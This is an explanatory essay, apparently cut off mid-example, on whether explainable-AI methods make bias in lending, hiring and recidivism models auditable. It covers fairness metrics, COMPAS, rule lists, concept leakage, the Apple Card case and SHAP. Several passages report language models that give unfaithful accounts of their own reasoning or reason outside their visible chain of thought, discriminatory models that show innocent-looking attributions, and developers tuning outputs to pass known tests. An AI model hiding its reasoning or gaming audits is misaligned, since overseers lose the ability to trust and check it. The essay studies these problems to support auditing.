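# Can explainable AI make bias in deep-learning decisions auditable?

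## What a bias audit must show

Explainable AI is a family of methods that explain how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Demand for these methods grew with deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, because nobody can tell just by inspecting such a network why it gave a particular answer. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts now use machine-learning models, some deep and some much simpler, to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or bail. When a model seems to treat some groups worse than others, researchers and policymakers often recommend explainable AI for finding and documenting the bias.

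Whether explainable AI can make bias auditable depends on what an audit must establish. A bias audit examines whether a system treats groups or individuals unfairly, and it is done either by someone other than the builder or on terms that others can check. Bias is auditable when an outsider can establish whether a stated kind of bias is present and can repeat the finding. A developer who finds an explanation troubling has learned something, but that does not meet this standard. A second examiner must be able to reach the same conclusion before anyone can hold a lender or a hospital to it.

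### From data to decision

A deep-learning model is one stage in a longer process. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lays out the steps. Someone picks a population, decides what to measure about its members, and chooses a target label, the quantity the model will learn to predict. Developers clean the data and set part of it aside for testing. They train several candidate models and keep the one that performs best on some measure. The chosen model outputs a score, often a probability, and somebody sets the threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no. A clerk, judge or doctor then uses the result to make decisions about people who may not resemble those in the data.

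Unfairness can enter at any of these steps, and Suresh and Guttag count six sources of it:

- Historical bias: the data accurately record a world that is itself unjust.
- Representation bias: the data hold too few examples of some group.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing meant, as when arrests stand in for crime.
- Aggregation bias: developers fit one model to groups that need different ones.
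- Evaluation bias: the test data or the performance measure do not suit the use.
- Deployment bias: people use the output in ways it was not built for.

Their example shows why the source of a bias matters to an auditor. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose model rates fewer women as suitable job candidates also collects more data, but the gap remains. His model learned from human ratings of candidates rather than their actual qualifications, so the new data only added more of the same ratings. An explanation of the trained model would not cover this choice of label, because it addresses only the step from input to score.

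That step works as follows. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function g:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the offset b are the network's parameters. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's prediction with the target label and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

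### Why a trained network is hard to read

A traditional credit scorecard might have ten inputs and ten weights, and a reader can easily see how many points a missed payment deducts. A large network has billions of weights, and its raw inputs are pixels or fragments of words, none of which means much alone. During training, the network also learns intermediate features that no engineer chose or labelled, such as a texture in an image or a tone in an application letter. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) states that engineers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it results in the behaviour they see.

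For years, another reason for pessimism was that each concept seemed to be spread across many neurons, with each neuron involved in many concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers therefore trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to re-express a network's activity as cleaner features.

Work published in 2026 challenged that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found it contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though these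 neurons mostly stood for related concepts. Cammarata goes furthest in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

Interpreting individual neurons is not yet enough to explain a decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of one) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number overall. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so explaining one output of a larger model means examining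 more neurons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. For now, an auditor of a large network has to work with partial explanations.

### Disparity, protected attribute, proxy

An auditor may look for an outcome disparity, the use of a protected attribute, or the use of a proxy for that attribute, and each needs separate evidence.

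An outcome disparity is a difference between groups in decisions or in error rates. Take a lender that refuses applicants whom its model flags as likely to default. The numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Would repay | 800 | 300 |
| Would repay, but refused | 80 | 60 |
| Would default | 200 | 200 |
| Would default, and refused | 120 | 140 |
| Approved in all | 800 | 300 |

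The demographic parity difference compares the rates of favourable decisions:

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 800/1,000 − 300/500 = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

The disparate impact ratio divides one group's rate by that of the most favoured group:

P(approved | B) / P(approved | A) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

The gap in false positive rates looks only at people whom the model flagged wrongly, here those who would have repaid:

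P(refused | would repay, B) − P(refused | would repay, A) = 60/300 − 80/800 = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

So a creditworthy applicant from group B runs twice the risk of a wrongful refusal. (An auditor who treats approval as the "positive" result would file the same people under false negatives, so the convention needs stating.)

Suppose a lender with perfect foresight refuses exactly the people who would default. It approves 800 from group A and 300 from group B, just as before. The parity difference is still 0.20 and the ratio still 0.75, but the gap in false positive rates is zero. The measures give different results because the groups have different base rates (the shares who would repay). Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, restate the general result that with unequal base rates, a model cannot satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates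 and calibration (a given score meaning the same risk in every group) all at once. An auditor therefore has to say which measure counts before drawing conclusions from the numbers. The false positive rate is also hard to measure in practice, because a lender seldom learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

These figures can be calculated without an explanation of the model, but they require enough data. With 50 applicants from each group, sampling error alone would put a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.38 around a measured parity difference of 0.20. With 1,000 from each, the interval narrows to about 0.16 to 0.24. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of more data and more access by simulation. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups, then trained a second network to estimate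 each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Provided the estimating network was not too small, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to more of the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Queries helped more because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be calculated from outputs alone. That reason should also apply to a real lender, but the exact figures will not, because the classifiers had five inputs and artificial data.

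An auditor can check directly whether a model uses a protected attribute, such as race, sex or religion, with a counterfactual test, which changes that attribute, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) builds a theory of auditing on this idea. It calls an input sensitive if changing it alone alters the prediction in at least one case. An auditor can test random pairs of cases that differ only in that input, but may need many of them. If the decision changes in one pair in a hundred, it takes about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

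Explanations can greatly shorten the search, at least for simple models. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. Suppose the builder returns, along with a decision, the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. The difference between the two inputs is parallel to the model's weights. If the inputs have the same value for the attribute in question, its weight is zero and the model does not use it, so the auditor needs only one query. Other explanations help less. Yadav and colleagues show that an "anchor", a region around the input within which the decision stays the same, may in the worst case give the auditor no information beyond the decision. Their proofs assume that the auditor knows the type of model and that the builder answers truthfully. A deep network has no single set of weights connecting input to decision,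 so comparing two inputs in this way mainly gives information about decisions for applicants similar to the one tested.

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a home zip code that stands in for race in loan decisions. To show that a model uses this proxy, an auditor must establish that the model responds to zip code and that zip code tracks race among the people concerned. The second fact is about a population, so no explanation of the model contains it. Even then, someone still has to judge whether the lender had a legitimate reason to use the input.

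A model can also treat people unequally when their outcomes are equal. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both are approved, but the model penalises debt more heavily for one than for the other. Outcome figures show no difference between them, yet if both had a little more debt, only one might get the loan.

### Kinds of explanation and kinds of access

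Explanations come in several forms. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow its rules or coefficients. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to a decision. SHAP, whose formula comes from game theory, and LIME are the best-known examples. Feature attribution is the typical post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's decision that a separate method produces. Concept-based methods test whether an idea people can name, such as stripes or a skin tone, affects the output. Training-point ranking orders the training examples by their influence on a decision. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. An internal direction is a direction in the space of a network's activations (the numbers its neurons put out) that corresponds to a concept such as gender, and researchers can measure or suppress it.

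The methods an auditor can use depend on the access the builder gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access to the weights and activations, with degrees of grey-box access in between. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the findings of internal tests. With black-box access, an auditor can calculate a parity figure, run a counterfactual test and use attribution methods that work by altering inputs. The auditor needs the activations to study internal directions and the training data to rank training points.

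*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that black-box access is not enough, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for only the tested cases.

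Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that whether an auditor needs to see inside a model depends on the task. For measuring a gap, outputs did nearly as well as internals. The researchers also tested whether auditors could catch a dishonest developer who answered queries with the model's response to some other input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made, but they improved as they saw more of the model's layers. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how much the developer can be trusted. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems rarely if ever give outside evaluators access to training data, model internals or the chain of thought.

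### The case for explainable AI, in four premises

A gap of 0.20 in approvals does not show what produced it. It may reflect a real difference in income, or a zip code standing in for race, or a label that recorded somebody's prejudice, and the remedies differ. Advocates of explainable AI expect an explanation to tell these apart. For that to amount to an audit, four things have to be true:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision.
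2. Unfair bias appears in it as reliance on something a person can recognise.
3. An auditor can spot that reliance without knowing in advance what to look for.
4. The auditor can record the finding, and others can repeat it.

Research has tended to take much of this for granted. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles and groups what they say about these benefits into seven typical claims. The broadest is that explainable AI helps achieve fairness, without specifying what kind. Three concern fairness as defined by a formal criterion: explanations let people report on fairness, analyse the sources of unfairness, and reduce unfairness. The other three concern people's own views of fairness, which explanations supposedly inform, make more favourable, or help build into a system.

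Deck and colleagues distinguish epistemic claims, which are about observing unfairness, from substantial claims, which are about changing it. An audit needs only epistemic claims. A method that is useless for repairing a model may still provide good evidence that the model is unfair, and a repair that lowers the score of a protected attribute may not reduce the harm.

Deck and colleagues' most important objection is to the claim, made in some of the articles, that low importance of the protected attribute guarantees demographic parity. They argue that low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness, and the invented lender shows why. It is not sufficient because, if the lender deletes group membership from its data, the attribute's importance drops to zero, but approvals can stay at 80% and 60% if zip code and job history closely track group membership. Nor is it necessary,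 because a lender that wants to approve the same share of both groups would normally need a different cut-off for each, since 80% of one and 60% of the other would repay. Group membership would then matter a great deal to decisions that satisfy demographic parity.

This seriously weakens the premise that bias appears as recognisable reliance, but does not refute it. An attribution score for sex cannot replace a measurement of group fairness, but if it is faithful, it can help show whether the model uses sex. Deck and colleagues also accept that importance scores can help check whether a model relies on legitimate features when people agree on what those are, for instance in image recognition. They surveyed what authors claim and did not test the methods. Their main database search dates from September 2022, before most of the work on today's language models.

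Several kinds of explanation may not reflect how a model actually decides. Deck and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models whose attributions looked innocent, a practice known as fairwashing. Casper and colleagues note that language models tend not to give their actual reasons when they explain their own decisions. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, so a reader can find less of that reasoning in its chain of thought. Popoola and Sheppard go furthest, concluding that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a decision process is fair. Certification is a demanding standard, however, and an explanation that only points to a suspicious input can still be useful if the auditor then changes that input and checks whether the decision changes.

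The special value of explainable AI therefore rests on the premise about discovery. An auditor who already suspects zip code can run a counterfactual test on it and needs no explanation. The guarantees that Yadav and colleagues prove all apply to this kind of case, since their auditor starts with a named feature of interest. But a counterfactual test checks only the features the auditor chooses. Explanations that only confirm suspicions are a convenience. To add something that outcome figures and counterfactual tests lack, they must reveal biases that nobody thought to test for.

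Findings can also be hard to repeat in practice. Several models can fit the same data about equally well yet yield different explanations, and Deck and colleagues warn that a builder could exploit this choice of models to obscure a problem. For others to repeat a finding, the auditor has to specify the exact version of the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the inputs. Where the fault lies in the label or the sampling, the auditor also needs data documentation, such as a datasheet, that records how the data were selected, labelled and processed.

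## Interpretable models in place of black boxes

If a model is simple enough to read, nobody has to ask whether an explanation of it is faithful. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, therefore recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers build interpretable models for decisions such as bail, parole and credit instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for anyone to follow, such as a deep network, or kept secret by its owner, whatever its complexity.

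### Rudin's argument

Her first premise is that no post-hoc explanation can be wholly faithful. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the black box. If it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person relying on it cannot tell which cases those are.

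This argument works against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but less well against a partial one. "Changing the zip code turned this refusal into an approval" can be entirely true of a network while leaving out nearly everything else about it. Rudin also points out that an imitation can reproduce the original model's predictions and still give a wrong account of how it reaches them, because the imitation may use different inputs. This objection is harder to answer. Where race is correlated with age and criminal record, an explanation could predict a risk score accurately from race even though the scoring model does not take race as an input. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) mentions a study in which explanation methods gave reassuring explanations of untrained models.

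The second premise is that interpretable models often predict about as well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as income or missed payments. Rudin offers a reason, though not a proof. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model did just as well on the contest's data.

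Based on these premises, Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Researchers usually test the second premise with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In lending, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen person who later defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A difference of 0.01 is one AUC point.

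*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), from Rudin's group, compared models that predict recidivism, a return to crime, in Broward County, Florida, and in Kentucky. For predictions over two years, the best interpretable and best non-interpretable models differed by 0.3 to 1.7 AUC points in Broward and by 0.7 to 0.9 in Kentucky. These gaps depend a little on which models count as interpretable. The study classed some logistic regressions as non-interpretable because they could have too many terms, but it classed as interpretable a type of model that may need a separate chart for every feature.

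In contrast, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a real loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model. On its data, a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. This 1.7-point gap equals the largest two-year gap in Broward, which Rudin's group considered approximately equal performance. The two sides therefore disagree less about the measurements than about how much a point or two of accuracy matters. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) also found trade-offs in parole data from Georgia, where no model was best on every criterion.

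### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example is recidivism prediction, because American courts use a risk score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS is not a deep network, and according to Rudin it is not a machine-learning model either, because experts designed it. Rudin adds that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the formula were public. It is a black box because its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that the company declined to share its calculations but disclosed that the 137 questions behind the score cover topics such as education and employment.

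The dispute began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The news organisation obtained scores from Broward County through a public records request and checked who was charged with a new offence within two years. It treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
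| Reoffended, but scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored higher risk, and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica took the first two rows as evidence of racial bias. Northpointe rejected the charge, using a different definition of fairness. Both could cite the same data because, as the third row shows, a higher-risk score meant nearly the same chance of reoffending in either group. The two definitions conflict because the base rates were unequal, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

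ProPublica also fitted a regression to find out what drove the scores. It reported that, with earlier and later offences, age and sex held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reply that this regression is a bad explanation of COMPAS. They plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. Northpointe's documentation implies that these points should lie on a straight line, but they formed a curve. After subtracting this curve from every score, they tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Including race improved the predictions only slightly, cutting the typical error in their best model from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at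 most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. The criminologists' reply to ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concludes that the news organisation failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased.

The reconstruction also has weaknesses. Rudin and her co-authors object that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published table uses three age bands. Those bands are still crude, since they treat an 18-year-old like a 24-year-old. Black defendants in the data were also younger, with a median age of 27 against 33, so some of the effect of age could still be mistaken for an effect of race. More seriously, Rudin and her co-authors did not have the answers to any of the 22 questions on work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. Outsiders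 could therefore establish and replicate the disparity in outcomes, but could not determine what caused it.

### Three rules instead of 137 questions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, showed what a readable alternative could look like. Their algorithm, CORELS, builds a list of if-then rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

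The penalty λ keeps the list short. At 0.005, the value in most of the recidivism tests, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. CORELS discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them beats the best list found so far, so it finishes with a proof that no better list exists among the rules it considered. For Broward County it produced this list, in which the first rule that fits a person decides:

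| Order | Condition | Prediction for the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male, aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| 3 | More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Anyone else | No arrest |

Lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time on held-out cases, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is well within the variation between test rounds. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

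An auditor can see at once that the list's predictions depend only on age, sex and prior offences. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a woman of the same age and record. This is direct use of a protected attribute, and the auditor can establish it by reading one line, without querying the model. People can then argue about whether the first rule is lawful or fair. The auditor can also see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that.

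Defendants benefit too. Rudin and colleagues describe how a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after an error in the data behind his COMPAS score. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed the score, because he did not have the formula. With the rule list, anyone can check whether correcting four prior offences to three changes the prediction. A short list also leaves less room for mistakes. If clerks enter 130 answers per form and get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

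The rules can also be challenged on how firmly the data support them. When Angelino and colleagues retrained CORELS on different portions of the data, most lists had three rules much like those above, but some had a fourth that predicted arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get a different prediction depending on which records the researchers trained on. The same can happen with a deep network, but finding out who is affected then takes many queries.

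### What reading the rules does not reveal

No rule mentions race, and none of the optimal lists used it even when Angelino and colleagues included it as an input. Yet the lists wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, in nearly the same pattern as COMPAS. This is probably because Black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences, 4.4 on average against 2.6. Rudin and colleagues found the same effect with a single rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants.

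The rules cannot show the size of this gap, because it depends on how age and criminal records are distributed among the people scored. They also cannot show any measurement bias in those records.

Once someone has measured the gap, a readable model makes it easier to investigate. The auditor can count the people each rule wrongly flags in each group, then ask whether that rule predicts well enough to justify the difference. Developers can also search for rules that meet a fairness limit. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) did this with the same COMPAS data. One list, limited by demographic parity, was right 58.1% of the time. Another was right 64.2% of the time under a limit that made a prediction of arrest about equally reliable in every group. Both are short lists that anyone can read. How much accuracy was lost depended heavily on the fairness measure, which is for courts and legislators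 to choose.

Reading a model also cannot show whether it suits the place that uses it. Rudin's group produced simple points systems for Broward and Kentucky. The Broward system gives points for youth and for past and recent charges, while the Kentucky system counts only prior arrests. Both look sensible, but interpretable models trained in Broward did 4.6 to 12.0 AUC points worse in Kentucky than models trained there.

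### A lender's models

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, July 2026) compares an interpretable model with a neural network, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Of the lender's borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within a year. Lacking data on ethnicity, Alcarva inferred membership of a disadvantaged group from surnames and clusters of postcodes. The interpretable model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability of default. The neural network was small, with two hidden layers.

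| Model | AUC | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |

Both original models have ratios below 0.80, a common warning sign, even though, according to Alcarva, neither received a protected attribute. Other inputs, such as income and behaviour on the lender's app, could act as proxies. Reweighing gives some training cases more influence than others, so that the weighted default rate is the same in both groups. It raised the logistic regression's ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered its AUC by 1.1 points.

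The network was 5.8 points more accurate than the logistic regression, so this comparison does not support Rudin's second premise. However, Alcarva did not try more flexible interpretable models, which might have narrowed the gap. The network's approvals were also less equal between groups. Alcarva found all of these disparities by comparing approvals between groups, a step that was still needed for the logistic regression despite its readable weights.

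Alcarva's exact figures call for caution. Alcarva reports that the logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often than other applicants, and that the ratio of the two approval rates was 0.67. Together these imply approval rates of only about 12% and 17%, which are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 78.5% when about 85% of borrowers repaid. The published coefficients also include one for group membership, at +0.36, although Alcarva writes that the models did not use it. If the regression did use it, part of the disparity came directly from group membership. Interpretability is useful here, because readers can spot this problem only because a logistic regression has coefficients to publish. But the lender's data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which account is right. The recidivism results rest on public data and are better evidence that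 a readable model can have a large outcome disparity.

### Named concepts for images and text

Rudin's recommendation is hard to apply to images and text, because a rule list built on pixels or word fragments would be as hard to understand as a network. Rudin agrees that short lists of inputs make no sense for images, and she proposes defining interpretability separately for each field. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's throat. The networks add up these similarities to get the final score, so the similarities are the model's actual calculation. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

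A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead. It works in two stages:

ĉ = g(x)  
ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, is a deep network that turns an image or text x into scores ĉ for concepts that people have named. The second stage, f, predicts the label ŷ from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum. For example, a model that screens application letters might use the concepts "holds the required licence", "has managed a team" and "has five years' experience". An auditor can read the weight of each concept. If the model has missed someone's licence, the auditor can correct that score and see whether the decision changes.

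All this assumes that a concept score contains only information about its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how this assumption fails through leakage, where scores also carry information from outside the named concepts. An applicant either holds the licence or does not, but the model's score can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives about 0.91 to men who hold the licence and 0.94 to women who hold it. The second stage can use that small difference to treat men and women differently, while the auditor sees only a weight on "licence". Leakage also makes correcting scores by hand less informative, because a correction removes the hidden information along with the mistake.

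*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's version of it and Y is the label. I stands for mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. So the model's licence score gives more information about who gets hired than whether the applicant actually has one. In inter-concept leakage, the representation of one concept carries extra information about another.

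High accuracy does not show that a model is free of leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a network represents each image as d numbers and straight boundaries separate the classes, then a number of random concepts proportional to d will very probably keep the classes separable. A model with enough concepts could therefore classify well even if the concepts' names meant nothing.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two more direct tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images or their classes, so a model that still classifies well must be getting information some other way. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something beyond the concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign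 of leakage. "Label-free" concept bottlenecks, which don't use human concept labels, leaked strongly because their second stage extracted class information from the exact values of the scores.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage, which is how much more a model's predicted concepts reveal about the label than the concepts' true values do. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth model scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. An auditor who looked only at leakage would have picked the one model whose concepts do not produce the decision.

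One remedy is a "hard" bottleneck, which rounds each score to yes or no before passing it on. This removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.94, but it can reduce accuracy if the named concepts leave out something the task needs. Some designs add a side channel around the concepts to recover that accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such channels as a direct route for leakage.

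In a bias audit, information about protected attributes matters most. An auditor could adapt the leakage measure by checking whether the concept scores predict an applicant's sex better than the true concept values do. This check requires the scores, the true values and a record of each applicant's sex, which an outsider with only black-box access would not have. Even a model that passed could favour men through an accurate concept such as "no gaps in employment", and the auditor would have to compare men's and women's hiring rates to find out by how much.

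## Credit limits set without knowing gender

In August 2019, Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card. Goldman Sachs decided who qualified and on what terms. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally share what they acquire. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too got far better terms than his wife. The entrepreneur blamed sex discrimination and the bank's algorithms, which a customer service agent could not explain to him. Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

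Gender was not an explicit input to the bank's model. *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on a blog for Bank of England staff, cites the case as an example of an outcome that feature attribution struggles to explain. It is unclear whether the model was a deep network. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) mentions a "complex underwriting model" and an "underlying statistical model", but does not say what type of model was used.

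### How the regulator tested the complaint

The Department, which enforces fair lending law in New York, looked for two forms of discrimination. The first was disparate treatment, which means using sex or marital status on purpose. The Department checked for this by reading several thousand pages of records and interviewing witnesses. The second was disparate impact, which means applying a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes. The Department checked for this by running a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, a method that can estimate whether women fared differently from men with the same credit characteristics.

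Using a regression, the Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Explanations played a smaller part. At the Department's request, the bank explained its decision on each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, none of which was an unlawful basis for a decision. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The explanations accounted for individual decisions, but only the regression could show how women fared across all the applications.

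The regression compared women with similar men, so it does not show whether women as a group received lower limits. The Department published no approval rates or average limits by sex, no coefficients, and no account of how it knew which applicants were women, so outsiders cannot repeat its audit. The Department also warned that lawful inputs such as income and credit history often reflect past discrimination, so a lender that uses only those inputs can still pass that discrimination on.

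### LIME and SHAP

An advocate of explainable AI would want to know which inputs accounted for any difference between women's and men's credit limits. Most practitioners would probably try feature attribution. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem.

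LIME explains one decision by approximating the model near that decision. It makes many altered copies of the application, has the model score each one, and counts the copies closest to the original more heavily. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. The user has to choose how many copies to make and how quickly their influence falls with distance from the original, and these choices can change the result.

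SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and they divide up the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The score of input i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ { |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! } × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

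The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. There are n inputs, and |S| of them are in S. The value v(S) is the expected prediction given only the inputs in S, so the square bracket is the change in that prediction when i is also revealed. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore an input's average effect on the prediction over all possible orders.

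Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, only these scores meet three conditions:

- The scores and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction.
- A missing input scores zero.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

An exact calculation for n inputs has to consider 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a million for 20 inputs, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

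The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide how to fill them in.

### The same decisions, two reports on gender

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a lender that approves everyone with a long credit history and nobody else. Among these applicants, 60% of the men and 30% of the women have a long history. The approval rates are therefore 0.60 and 0.30, which gives a difference of 0.30 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. An auditor uses SHAP to explain the approval of one man, with gender and credit history as the two inputs.

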